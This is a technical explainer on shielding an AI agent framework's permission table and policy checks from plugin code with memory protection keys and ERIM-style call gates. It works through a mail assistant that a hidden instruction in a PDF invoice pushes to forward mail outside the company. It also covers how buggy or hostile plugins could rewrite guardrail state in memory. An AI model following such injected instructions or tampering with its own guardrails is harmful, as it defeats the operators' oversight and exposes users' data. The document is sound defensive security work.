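# Memory protection keys for shielding an AI agent's permissions and safety checks from plugin code

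## Agent plugins and the permission state they share memory with

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. Much of that software comes from third parties, and many agent frameworks load it into the same running program that holds the rules on what the agent may do. A bug in the third-party code can then damage the rules, and a hostile author can rewrite them. Memory protection keys, a processor feature that controls access to different parts of a program's memory separately, can block access to the rules while the third-party code runs.

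### Agents, tools and permissions

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) The loop starts when a message or a timer event arrives. The agent framework, meaning the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and a description of each available tool. The model outputs text that may contain a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The framework parses the call and runs the tool's code, which is the only part of the loop that accesses files, mailboxes or the network. The framework then appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either calls another tool or finishes.

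A plugin is third-party code that an agent framework loads or calls to give the agent a tool. A model can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email or a web page, so a framework that ran every call the model requested would be easy to misuse. Frameworks therefore keep a permission table, the data that sets out which tools an agent may use, with which arguments and on whose authority. The policy check is the code that consults the table and allows or refuses each call. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for agent extensions, an action runs only if the current session has an entry for that kind of action and the input meets the entry's constraints.

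The running example is an office assistant with three tools, which read the user's mail, send mail, and convert PDF attachments to text. The company's developers wrote the mail tools. The PDF converter is a third-party plugin that contains a native library, meaning machine instructions that the processor runs directly, usually compiled from C or C++. The permission table has three rows.

| Tool | Arguments allowed | Authority |
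|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The user's own mailbox | User |
| Send mail | Recipients at company addresses only | Administrator |
| Convert PDF | Attachments in the user's mailbox | User |

Suppose an outsider sends a PDF invoice whose text tells the assistant to forward the month's correspondence to an address outside the company. The model may follow this instruction and request a send-mail call. The policy check reads the send-mail row, finds that the recipient does not match, and blocks the call. The table therefore protects the company even when the model follows a malicious instruction, provided that the row still holds the administrator's settings.

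The permission check usually depends on more than the rows of the permission table. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy language whose rules can cap how many times an agent calls a function, or require the user's consent before a call. To enforce such rules, a framework has to keep a running count of calls and a record of approvals. Guardrail state is the permission table together with all such settings, approvals and counters.

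### What code in one process can reach

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs in a privileged processor mode. It keeps processes apart by giving each one an address space, a private range of numbered memory locations. Address 5,000 in the mail program and address 5,000 in the browser refer to different places in physical memory. The kernel manages an address space in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and a page is the smallest block to which access rules apply. A process needs a system call, a request to the kernel, for anything beyond its own memory, such as opening a file or sending data over the network. It also uses system calls to change the access rules on its own pages.

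The processor checks those rules on every memory access. The ordinary check considers the address, the kind of access (read, write or execute) and whether the processor is running kernel or ordinary code, but not which function or library the instruction belongs to. The hardware therefore treats a write by the PDF library the same as a write by the policy check. The permission table must be on a writable page at least some of the time because administrators edit it and counters change. While the page is writable, every instruction in the process can write to it.

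Running the plugin on its own thread does not protect the permission state. A thread is one sequence of instructions within a process, and all the threads of a process share its address space. The framework could mark the page holding the state read-only between updates, which would catch some accidents. But that setting applies to the whole process, so plugin threads can also write to the page whenever the policy check updates a counter, and any code in the process can call the kernel to make the page writable again. Private variables give even less protection against native code, because the compiler or interpreter enforces them and a native library's instructions pass through neither when they run.

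If a write from the PDF library changes the send-mail row, nothing else has to look wrong. The policy check runs its own code correctly, reads the altered row, and lets the mail go out.

### OpenClaw's in-process plugins

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first released in November 2025, is a well-documented case. Its GitHub repository had passed 360,000 stars by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. Its central process, the Gateway, connects the agent to chat services and tools. Operators write a permission table for each agent in the form of lists of allowed and denied tools. A sample configuration in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* allows a "family" agent to use the tool for reading files but denies it the tools that write files, run commands or control a browser.

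On the same page, the developers warn that plugins run in-process with the Gateway and ask operators to "treat them as trusted code". They spell out the consequences in OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the project's architecture reference. Nothing sandboxes a native plugin, and once loaded it has the same standing in the process as OpenClaw's core code. A bug in it can crash the Gateway, and a malicious one amounts to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process. ("Native" here means built for OpenClaw's own plugin interface. Such plugins are typically JavaScript, not machine code.)

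The developers apply the same trust boundary to operating-system commands. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), a database entry dated 3 March for one of the project's security advisories, covers the function plugins use to run these commands. It rates the issue as medium severity and describes the advisory as a clarification that plugins run in-process and that OpenClaw treats them as trusted code.

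OpenClaw's main precautions against bad plugins apply before the plugins load. Operators can restrict which plugins load, pin exact versions, and run their own checking command at installation. OpenClaw does not block dangerous code during installation, and its allowlist checks a plugin's identifier but not its origin. An optional container can confine tools or the entire Gateway, but a plugin inside the Gateway still shares memory with the Gateway's data.

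This position is coherent for an operator who reviews every plugin, but it is harder to sustain at the scale Pirch and colleagues describe, with marketplaces that offer over a million skills (written instructions for an agent, which can bundle their own tools). They also report that the security company VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, and that OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. Those figures cover OpenClaw and its ecosystem as a whole and do not measure how often, if ever, a plugin has altered permission data in memory.

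Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four enforce file permissions at the same privilege level at which they process input.

### A policy engine beside the agent

Some developers add a dedicated policy engine to a framework that lacks one. Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes an engine that intercepts every action before it runs, takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases, and attaches through frameworks' existing extension points. In Microsoft's own Agent Framework, the engine is middleware, code that runs between the agent's request and the action. A follow-up post from May (Microsoft, 2026) places governance and audit "in the same process" as the agent.

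The launch post likens the engine to a kernel for AI agents. Like a kernel, the engine sits in the path of each call, but it lacks a kernel's memory protection. An operating system's kernel keeps its data on pages that ordinary programs cannot write, and middleware has no such pages. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges agent defences by an older standard for any component that guards access, which requires that programs cannot bypass the component or tamper with it, and that its correctness can be verified. Middleware can cover every call that goes through the framework, but it cannot resist tampering by plugin code that can write to its memory.

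Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that does not provide kernel or hardware isolation, and recommends containers and network rules as a further layer. According to the document, the engine refuses an action if an error occurs during evaluation, but with no policies loaded it allows every action unless the operator has chosen strict mode. An operator who keeps this default relies on the policy set being present and intact in memory at every tool call.

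### Tools that run as separate programs

Many tools run outside the agent's process. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the framework sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which can be a separate program, and waits for a reply. If the PDF converter ran as a separate program, its library would have its own address space, and a stray write could damage only the converter. *Quine* (2026) goes further and runs each agent as an operating-system process, so a child agent's crash cannot corrupt its parent's memory.

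Where a tool runs and where its calls are checked are separate choices. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) compares four positions for the check: a wrapper around each tool function in the agent's own process, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that runs before a coding agent uses a tool. The in-process wrapper receives every argument and the tool's definition, but not the network address the tool will contact. The MCP gateway gets the tool's name and arguments from the message, but has to take the caller's identity from its own configuration. A check inside the process can therefore have more information about the call, which is a reason to keep it there.

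Speed is a weaker reason to run policy checks inside the agent's process. Bodea and colleagues measured 39.8 milliseconds for a check outside the agent, hundreds of times Microsoft's figure for its in-process engine. But the model took about 1.67 seconds to serve a request, so the check added less than 2.5 percent to that time.

### Buggy, compromised and malicious plugins

How much a barrier inside the process is worth depends on what has gone wrong with the plugin.

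A buggy plugin can corrupt permissions by accident. Suppose the PDF library miscalculates the size of an image, writes past the end of its buffer, and hits the send-mail row. The process may crash, or the row may now match addresses it should not. Because nobody is trying to bypass the barrier in this case, it only needs to turn the write into a fault.

A compromised plugin also contains a memory error in code written without malice, but an attacker has crafted a document to exploit the error. While the converter handles that document, the attacker controls part of what the process does. A barrier now has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, including attempts to misuse the framework's own code for opening the protected pages. The attacker has to start inside the converter, with whatever the memory error allows, in a process whose code other people wrote.

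An attacker who writes a malicious plugin faces fewer limits, because they choose every instruction in it, may know exactly how the barrier works, and don't need a memory error. The plugin's code can also run as soon as the framework loads it, so the barrier must be in place before then, not just before the first tool call. A defence that stops every stray write by a buggy converter may do nothing against one designed to get around it.

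### Where the evidence comes from

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that uses protection keys to guard an agent framework's permission table, though a company could be doing so privately. The nearest published design is Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, which runs the policy engine at a more privileged level of a virtual machine than the agents and gives each agent its own address space. The prototype does not yet include the privilege levels, and protection keys appear only in the paper's discussion of related work.

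Other recent systems also move enforcement out of the agent's process. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent in a small virtual machine with the monitor outside it, and *ActPlane* (2026) enforces policy in the Linux kernel, at the points where an agent starts programs, opens files or makes network connections. In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from page protection to describe labels on the pieces of text an agent remembers, which record where each piece came from and what it may be used to justify. Their design would work in software but has not yet been implemented.

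Li and colleagues searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They found none for 65 of the mechanisms, mostly protections. They also observe that existing sandboxes confine the agent as a whole and add no protection inside it.

Evidence on protection keys has to come from web servers, language runtimes and cloud platforms, where engineers have used the keys to protect sensitive data from less trusted code in the same process. The memory layout is close to that of an agent framework, but a busy server may cross the boundary between trusted and less trusted code thousands of times a second, whereas an agent would cross it a few times per tool call. Measurements on servers therefore probably overstate the slowdown for an agent. The security results need more careful interpretation, because many of those systems exist to stop code from reading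 a secret such as an encryption key, while a permission table mainly needs protection against writes.

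## How protection keys restrict access to memory

Protection keys add a second set of access rules to the ordinary, process-wide page permissions. Each page has a small number, its protection key, and each thread has a key register that holds an access rule for every key. A thread can give up its own access to the permission table by changing its register, while another thread keeps its access.

### One memory access on x86

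Suppose an instruction in the PDF library tries to write to the send-mail row. The processor first looks up the row's page in the page table, where the kernel keeps an entry for each page with its physical location and ordinary permissions. On 64-bit x86 processors that support protection keys, four bits of that entry (bits 59 to 62, according to Intel's processor manual) hold the page's key, a number from 0 to 15.

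The processor then checks the key register, called PKRU on x86. It has 32 bits, two for each key. For key number *i*, bit 2*i* is the access-disable bit and bit 2*i* + 1 is the write-disable bit, counting from bit 0 on the right. Setting the access-disable bit to 1 blocks all data reads and writes on pages with that key, while setting the write-disable bit to 1 blocks only writes. If both bits are 0, only the ordinary permissions apply.

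A write succeeds only if the ordinary permissions and the key register both allow it. Keys can only remove rights, as the Linux man-pages' *pkeys(7)* explains, so a page that the kernel has marked read-only stays read-only whatever the register contains.

If either check fails, the processor abandons the write and raises a page fault, which passes control to the kernel. Linux then sends the process a segmentation-fault signal, SIGSEGV, which ends the process unless the program has its own handler. *Memory Protection Keys*, the Linux kernel's documentation of the feature, lists one signal code for key violations and another for violations of ordinary permissions. A developer investigating a crash can therefore tell whether a protection key blocked the plugin's access.

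By default, a blocked write in the PDF library crashes the whole assistant. That is safer than sending mail under altered rules, but it lets a bad PDF stop the service. *Unlimited Lives* (Gülmez, Nyman and colleagues, 2022) presents a library that avoids the shutdown. It runs risky code in a separate keyed region, and after a fault it discards that region and returns the program to the point before the call. The slowdown stayed below 7.2 percent on the Memcached data store and the NGINX web server. The library restores only memory, so it cannot undo anything the risky code has already sent or received.

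On x86, protection keys restrict data accesses but not instruction fetches, so a thread that isn't allowed to read a page can still execute the code on it. This gap doesn't expose the permission table, which is data. But a key can't stop the PDF library from jumping into the policy check's code, so the framework needs a call gate to control where the trusted code starts running.

### The bits for the permission table

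For example, the framework could put the permission table on a page with key 1 and leave the rest of its memory on key 0, the default. Key 1 uses bit 2 of the register (access disable), worth 4, and bit 3 (write disable), worth 8. With every other bit at 0, the register has four possible values, which programmers usually write in hexadecimal with the prefix 0x.

| Register value | Write-disable bit | Access-disable bit | What the thread can do with the permission table |
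|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0 | 0 | 0 | Read and write |
| 0x8 | 1 | 0 | Read only |
| 0x4 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0xC | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

With 0x8 in the register, the PDF library can read the row that restricts mail to company addresses, but writing to it causes a fault. The policy check can read the table under the same setting and needs 0x0 only when it updates a counter or when an administrator edits a row. The value 0x4 blocks reads as well as writes, which matters if the guardrail state includes anything confidential, such as a record of who approved what.

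These values leave keys 2 to 15 open. Linux starts a process with access only to key 0, so the access-disable bits of the unused keys would usually be 1 as well. The register would then contain 0x55555558 for a read-only permission table.

A permission bit set to 1 forbids access, according to both Intel's manual and the kernel documentation. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018), a widely read paper, presents a system that isolates parts of a process with protection keys. One of its footnotes wrongly describes a 1 as granting access and sets the four lowest bits to 1 to open keys 0 and 1. On a real processor, that value would cut the thread off from both the protected data and its ordinary memory.

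### A separate rule for each thread

Each logical core has its own key register. When the kernel switches a core from one thread to another, it saves the first thread's register value and loads the second's, so each thread keeps its own access rights. The thread running the policy check can therefore have 0x0 in its register while it updates a counter, and a thread running the PDF library still has 0x8.

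If the framework calls the plugin on the framework's own thread, as many frameworks do, both run with the same register value. The framework then has to restrict access to the table before each call into the plugin and restore it afterwards.

On Linux, a new thread inherits the access rights of the thread that created it, so a plugin thread that the framework starts while the permission table is open also starts with access to the table. A signal handler, which is a function that interrupts a thread to deal with an event, runs with default rights instead of the thread's own, which return when the handler finishes. The default rights allow access only to memory with key 0, so a handler that needs the permission table must open it first.

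Per-thread rules can also surprise programmers who expect a permission to apply to every thread. Linux uses protection keys internally when a program asks for execute-only memory, which the program can run but not read. Park, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *libmpk* that the kernel applied the restriction only to the thread that made the request, so another thread might still read the code.

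A thread changes the register with a single instruction, WRPKRU, without a system call or any change to the page table. This is faster than changing ordinary permissions, which requires the kernel to clear old page-table entries from the small cache where the processor keeps recently used ones. However, native code in a plugin can run the same instruction unless something else prevents it. For this reason, the Linux man-pages warn that keys "have not been primarily designed as a security feature".

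### The Linux calls

Programs manage the keys with system calls. `pkey_alloc` reserves a key, `pkey_mprotect` attaches it to a range of pages, and `pkey_free` releases the key. The kernel documentation includes a short example.

1. The program calls `pkey_alloc`, which returns a key number. It also passes the thread's initial rights for the key, in this case with writing disabled.
2. It obtains a page of memory with no ordinary permissions at all, so nothing can read or write it yet.
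3. It calls `pkey_mprotect`, which gives the page ordinary read and write permission and attaches the key in one step. The thread can now read the page but not write to it, because the key register withholds the right that the page table grants.
4. To change the data, the program calls `pkey_set` to clear the write-disable bit, makes the change, and calls `pkey_set` again to restore the bit.
5. When it no longer needs the data, it releases the page and then frees the key.

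`pkey_set` is an ordinary function, not a system call. On x86 it reads the key register, changes the two bits for the given key and writes the result back. A framework could do the first three steps at startup, before it loads any plugin, and repeat the fourth whenever an administrator edits the send-mail row. Any code that runs on that thread between the two `pkey_set` calls can write to the table, so the code between them should be short and should not call a plugin.

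The second step prevents other code from writing to the page in the brief interval before it receives its key, which could happen if the page began with ordinary write permission.

The kernel tries to apply the same rules when it accesses memory on a program's behalf. According to the documentation, if a thread asks the kernel to read a file into a page that the thread's key register blocks, the request is refused just as a direct access would be. The documented exception is work that the kernel hands to its own threads, which can happen with io_uring, an interface for file and network operations. This work runs with a default register value and may not follow the calling thread's rules.

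A program cannot assume that it will get a key. The processor or kernel may lack the feature, or other code in the process may have taken every key. The Linux man-pages recommend calling `pkey_alloc` and checking whether it succeeds, and advise that programs be able to work without keys. This advice suits a program that uses keys to catch bugs, but a framework that relies on keys to protect permissions would leave those permissions unprotected if it ran without them, and its operator would need to know.

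### What the operations cost

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues report that writing to the key register takes 11 to 260 processor cycles. They measured this on a 2.6 GHz Intel server, where 260 cycles take a tenth of a microsecond. It is somewhat unclear what the range covers, because the paper's introduction applies it to the register write and its evaluation applies it to a switch between two parts of a program.

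Most of the spread comes from what the processor is doing at the time. Processors normally work on many instructions at once and out of order, but they must not move a memory access across a WRPKRU, so a write to the register delays the instructions after it. Park and colleagues saw this delay when they placed simple additions before and after a WRPKRU, and the additions after it always took longer.

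Switches also take longer when they are rare. In ERIM's tests isolating the SQLite database library from the Node.js JavaScript runtime, a switch took more than 100 cycles only when there were fewer than 2,000 switches a second. At such low rates, the processor had dropped the switching code from its cache and had to fetch it again. An agent framework would switch far less often than that, so the upper end of the range is a better guide. Even so, ten register writes per tool call at 260 cycles each would take about a microsecond, which is negligible next to the model's response time.

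The system calls take longer. Park and colleagues timed them in 2018 on a Xeon Gold 5115. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) timed them again on a newer Xeon Gold 6438Y+.

| Operation | Cycles, 2018 (Linux 4.14) | Cycles, 2026 (Linux 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the key register | 23.3 | 17.8 |
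| Allocate a key | 186.3 | 272.8 |
| Free a key | 137.2 | 268.4 |
| Attach a key to a page | 1,104.9 | 447.8 |

The two columns differ in both processor and kernel, so the table cannot show which made attaching a key faster or allocating one slower. In both years, the register write was by far the fastest operation. A framework would perform the others mainly at startup.

An ordinary permission change to one page took 1,094 cycles in the 2018 tests, and the time grew with the number of pages. The time for a register write doesn't depend on how many pages share the key or whether they are adjacent, which is a large advantage for a data store that protects gigabytes of memory. A permission table might fill a page or two and change a few times per tool call, so the slower method would be fast enough for a framework. The framework would benefit more from having a separate rule for each thread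 than from the extra speed.

### Sixteen keys, and what happens when one returns

Four bits in each page-table entry allow 16 keys. Linux assigns all memory to key 0 unless a program chooses another, which leaves 15, and execute-only memory takes one more if a program uses it. Once all the keys are taken, `pkey_alloc` fails. All the code in a process shares these keys, including third-party libraries that may reserve some without the main program's knowledge (Park, Lee and Kim, 2023, *Memory Protection Keys*). A larger register would not by itself allow more keys, because each page-table entry would also need more bits to identify them. With 512 keys, each entry would need nine bits.

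One protected region for guardrail state fits easily within this limit. A framework that also gave each plugin its own region would run out of keys at around 14 plugins.

Freeing a key can expose memory that the key still protects, because `pkey_free` marks the key as available but doesn't remove it from the pages that carry it. If the framework frees key 1 while the permission table is still on a page with that key, and the PDF library then allocates a key to guard its own cache, the library may get key 1. When the library makes its cache writable, it also makes the permission table writable, and the error isn't visible in either program's own code.

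Freeing a key while pages still have it is dangerous even before another library gets the key. According to the Linux man-pages' *PKEY_ALLOC(2)*, the kernel is guaranteed to preserve a key's bits in the register only while the key is allocated. Once the key is free, the kernel may change those bits, which would change access to any page that still has the key.

The kernel could prevent this by searching for leftover pages at every `pkey_free`, but its developers judged the search too slow and left the check to applications. An application can search the kernel's list of its memory regions for any that still carry the key. A framework that protects one permission table for as long as it runs can avoid this search by never freeing the key.

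Park and colleagues wrote libmpk to address both problems. At startup, the library takes all the hardware keys from the kernel and keeps them. The program can use any number of virtual keys instead, and libmpk hides which hardware key each one maps to. Because hardware keys no longer return to the kernel's pool, no other part of the process can receive one that is still assigned to memory pages.

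libmpk treats the hardware keys like slots in a cache. When a thread opens a group of pages whose virtual key already has a hardware key, libmpk only changes the register. Otherwise, it picks the hardware key that has gone unused the longest, moves that key's pages back to key 0, and removes their ordinary permissions so that they stay inaccessible. It then assigns the hardware key to the new group. Reassigning a key this way requires system calls and is much slower than changing the register. If threads are using every hardware key, the request fails and the thread has to wait or give up.

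libmpk also guards against a subtler fault. A program normally stores its key numbers in variables, and if a memory error changes one of them, correct code may open the wrong pages. The library therefore requires virtual keys to be constants in the program's code. It keeps its own records on memory that the application can read but only the kernel can write.

Park and colleagues used libmpk to protect the private keys in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and planted a bug modelled on Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. When they triggered the bug, the program crashed before it could read a decoy key. Across OpenSSL, Memcached and JavaScript engines, libmpk slowed programs by less than 1 percent compared with unprotected versions. The design assumes an attacker who can corrupt data but cannot run arbitrary code, so it would suit a framework with a buggy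 PDF library but is not designed to stop a plugin written by a hostile author.

### Arm processors, and AMD's place on the list

Arm's version of protection keys is the Permission Overlay Extension, which it added to its processor specification in 2022. Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 To Support Arm's Permission Overlay Extension* reported its arrival in the kernel, where programs use it through the same `pkey` calls as on x86. Each page-table entry has three bits for the key, which gives eight keys. The POR_EL0 register has 64 bits and holds four permission bits for each key.

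The sets list the rights a thread has, unlike the x86 bits, which list the rights it lacks. As on x86, the register can only remove rights. LLVM's *Add support for the Permission Overlay Extension*, a change to the compiler project's debugger, gives the example of a page with ordinary read and write permission whose key allows reading and executing. The thread can only read the page, because reading is the only right that both the page's ordinary permissions and its key allow.

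Arm's keys also cover instruction fetches, so a framework on Arm could stop a plugin's thread from executing the code on a protected page, which the x86 keys cannot do. But the framework would have half as many keys to share among its components.

On Arm processors that include the Permission Overlay Extension, a program can change its memory access rights without going through the kernel. Some older papers describe Arm as unsuitable for fast switching. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, for example, wrote that a program on Arm had to go through the kernel to change its rights, but they were describing an earlier feature called memory domains.

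On x86, Intel's server processors have had protection keys since Skylake, and its desktop and laptop processors since Tiger Lake. AMD has supported them since Zen 3, as Gülmez and colleagues noted in 2022, but the kernel documentation still lists "Future AMD CPUs". That wording dates from 2020, when Moger, in *arch/x86*, announced support in AMD's next generation of server chips. In January 2026 Tang, in *Documentation/protection-keys*, resubmitted a one-line correction after testing an AMD 5900X with the sample program from the Linux manual. The program uses a key to block access to a page, then crashes, as intended, when it tries to read the page.

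### Protection keys are not memory tagging

"Hardware tagging" can refer to protection keys or to memory tagging, which catch different faults. The two are easy to confuse because the Linux manual uses "tagging" for assigning a key to a page, and both features use four-bit numbers on common hardware.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a tag. Each pointer (a value that holds a memory address) also carries a tag, stored in bits the address doesn't use. On each access, the processor compares the two tags and raises a fault if they differ. Depending on the mode, the fault occurs at the instruction that made the access or the next time the program enters the kernel.

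In the example of the PDF library that miscalculates the size of an image, the memory allocator might have given the image buffer tag 5 and the data after it tag 9. When the library writes past the end of the buffer, its pointer still has tag 5, so the processor detects the mismatch, even if the neighbouring data also belongs to the library. A protection key would not stop a write to that neighbouring data, because the library is allowed to write to its own pages. The key would stop the write only if it reached the permission table's page.

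If the library writes to the permission table through a valid pointer with the correct tag, memory tagging allows the write because the pointer's tag matches the block's. The protection key still blocks it, because the rule in the thread's register forbids writes to that page through any pointer.

| | Protection keys | Memory tagging (Arm MTE) |
|---|---|---|
| What the processor compares | The page's key with the thread's register | The pointer's tag with the memory block's tag |
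| Smallest unit | A page, usually 4 KiB | 16 bytes |
| Fault it catches | Access to a region that the thread has closed | A pointer used outside its buffer, or after the program has freed the memory |
| Certainty | Every forbidden data access fails while the rule is in force | A wrong pointer can have the right tag by chance |
| Main running cost | Changes to the register | Tag handling on memory accesses and allocations |

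A four-bit tag has only 16 values, so if an allocator picks tags at random, about one stray pointer in 16 will match the tag of the block it hits. Allocators can improve on this in particular cases. When Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted the Redis data store, they gave neighbouring regions different tags and reserved one tag for freed memory.

Protection keys and memory tagging also slow programs at different points. Protection keys add no time to ordinary memory accesses and slow a program only when it changes the register. In the database study's tests on an Ampere server, memory tagging barely slowed reads, but the processor had to load the existing tag before each store. In one write-heavy test, this raised data-cache misses from 179 million to 468 million. Whole databases generally slowed down by 10 percent or less.

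An agent framework could use tagging to catch many of the PDF library's memory errors early and a key to stop the rest from reaching the permission table. Today's x86 servers offer only the keys, though a tagging feature named ChkTag is coming.

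## Putting a permission table behind a call gate

A protection key on the permission table's page does little by itself, because native code anywhere in the process can rewrite the key register and open the page. The standard published answer is ERIM, which Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2019. It divides a process into two components and controls how a thread moves between them.

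### Two components and two invariants

The trusted component is the part of the process that may open the protected pages. All other code belongs to the untrusted component. The protected pages have their own key, and the rest of memory, including the ordinary heap and stacks, stays on the default key. Trusted code can use both kinds of memory, while untrusted code can use only memory on the default key.

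ERIM maintains two invariants:

1. While untrusted code runs, the protected memory stays closed.
2. The protected memory opens only together with a jump to a fixed entry point in the trusted component, and it closes when the trusted component returns control.

The first invariant stops a stray write to the permission table. The second is needed because x86 keys cannot stop a stray thread from jumping into the middle of the policy check, past the comparison that would refuse a recipient. If the table is closed, the thread faults when it touches the table. But if a thread could open the table and then choose where to jump, it could carry on from the middle with full access. Tying the opening to the jump ensures that trusted code with access to the table has always started from its beginning.

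Both invariants would fail if untrusted code could use another instruction to change the key register, so ERIM inspects code before allowing the process to run it.

### The call gate step by step

The call gate is the short sequence of instructions that every thread runs to enter and leave the trusted component. Suppose, as before, that the permission table has key 1 and that keys 2 to 15 are unused. Setting the register to 0x55555550 then opens the table, and setting it to 0x55555554 closes the table to both reads and writes.

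1. The gate loads the opening value into a general-purpose register, and the WRPKRU instruction copies it into the key register.
2. The thread goes straight to the entry point of the trusted component.
3. The trusted code does its work.
4. The gate loads the closing value and runs WRPKRU a second time.
5. The gate compares the value it has just written with the closing value, which is a constant in its own code. If they differ, it ends the program.
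6. If they match, the thread returns to the untrusted code.

The comparison in step 5 guarantees that no thread continues into untrusted code with the table open. It is needed even though step 4 has just loaded the constant, because WRPKRU copies whatever value the general-purpose register holds, and a thread with corrupted control flow could reach that instruction without loading the constant first. The first WRPKRU needs no such check, because a thread can go from it only to the trusted entry point.

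A round trip through the gate takes two register writes, a few ordinary instructions and one branch. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues timed it with a function that adds a constant to a number. A direct call to the function took 8 processor cycles without the gate and 69 with it. A call through a pointer took 19 cycles without the gate and 99 with it. One of the simplest Linux system calls, which returns the current process's ID, took 152 cycles.

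### Stacks, arguments and results

The gate changes only a thread's access rights, so the trusted component must handle everything else, starting with the stack. A thread's stack holds the local variables and return addresses of the functions it is running. Both trusted and untrusted components can write to ordinary stacks. In a single-threaded program, this does not endanger a policy check in progress, because no untrusted code runs until the check finishes.

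If the agent runs several threads, the PDF library on one thread can overwrite another thread's stack while that thread is halfway through a policy check. Changing a local variable could turn a refusal into an approval, and changing a return address could send the thread to the wrong code while it still has access to the permission table. The trusted component therefore needs a private stack in protected memory for each thread, and it switches to that stack at the entry point.

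A private stack also helps a single-threaded program that handles secrets, because untrusted code can later read anything the trusted code leaves on a shared stack. The gate does not clear the processor's registers, so trusted code that has worked with a password must wipe it from them before returning.

The gate also does not pass arguments or results. The caller cannot write to protected memory, so the two components exchange data through a buffer in ordinary memory, which any other thread can change at any time. Another thread could, for example, change a recipient just after the policy check reads it. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, recommend that trusted code immediately copy incoming data to private memory and check the copy before doing anything else with it. They also recommend that the trusted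 side allocate the buffers, so that it knows their real size and need not rely on an address from the caller. Trusted code can write to its own table, so following a bad address could damage it.

Copying data into a protected region can take longer than opening and closing the gate. *Friend or Foe Inside?* (Gülmez, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a library for programs in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors but cannot check the C libraries that a program calls. The library runs the C code in a region with its own key. It converts the arguments to plain bytes, copies them into the region, rebuilds them there, and returns the result the same way. The paper attributes most of the overhead of isolation to this kind of conversion and copying and to memory management, whether the C code runs in a keyed region or in a separate process. A policy check needs only a tool's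 name and arguments, usually a few hundred bytes, but copying a large PDF into a region for the converter would take far longer than opening and closing the gate.

### The mail assistant as two components

The office assistant from earlier shows how these parts could fit an agent framework. The mapping is an illustration, not a published system.

| Part of ERIM | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|
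| Protected memory | The permission table, call counters, approvals and the private stacks |
| Trusted component | The policy check and the function that edits the table |
| Entry points | "Check this call" and "edit this row" |
| Untrusted component | The PDF plugin and the rest of the framework |
| Shared buffer | The tool's name, its arguments and the verdict |

ERIM's start-up code runs before the main program. It reserves the key, sets aside a pool of protected memory and leaves the register set to deny access to that memory. The framework then loads the permission table through the gate before it loads the PDF plugin.

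Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an invoice summary to a colleague in accounts. The model requests a send-mail call. The framework writes the tool's name and the recipient into the shared buffer and enters the gate, which sets the register to 0x55555550. At the entry point, the policy check moves to its private stack, copies the request into protected memory and finds the send-mail row. The recipient has a company address, so the check increments the sent-message counter and writes its approval into the shared buffer. The gate sets the register to 0x55555554, confirms the value and returns. The framework reads the approval and sends the mail.

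Later the converter opens another attachment, overruns its image buffer, and tries to write to the send-mail row. The register has held 0x55555554 throughout, since the framework and the plugin are both untrusted and run with the same rights. The processor blocks the write, so the row still restricts mail to company addresses, and the kernel ends the process with a signal.

Ending the process interrupts work and can also weaken security. Gülmez and colleagues, whose rollback library avoids such shutdowns, observe that a restart can erase security state held only in memory, such as a count of failed logins. If the permission table caps outgoing mail at 20 messages a day, a crash at message 19 would reset the count. To prevent this, the framework would have to save the count outside the process before allowing each call.

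The last step of the example is also vulnerable, because the approval and the recipient that the mail tool is about to use both sit in ordinary memory. A stray write to either causes no fault, so the mail could still go to the wrong address even with the table intact and the check correct.

One remedy is to put the sending code behind the gate as well, or at least something it needs to send a message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar monitor that doesn't use protection keys. Before an agent's action runs, the monitor queries a separate policy engine. In one example, it blocks an email to an outside address because of labels on the data the message would carry. When the engine allows a web request, the monitor can add the credential on the server side. Similarly, if the mail assistant kept its mail password in protected memory, the trusted component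 could use the password only for the message it had checked.

Another remedy is to trust more of the program. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research works on dividing programs into isolated parts, distinguishes a safebox, which protects one trusted part from the rest of the program, from a sandbox, which confines one untrusted part. The mapping in the table is a safebox around the policy check. A sandbox around the PDF plugin would make the entire framework trusted, so the plugin couldn't reach the recipient, the verdict or the mail tool's own data either. But every bug in the framework would then be a bug in trusted code. The sandbox is harder to get right than the safebox, but it protects against more of what can go wrong between a check and the action it permits.

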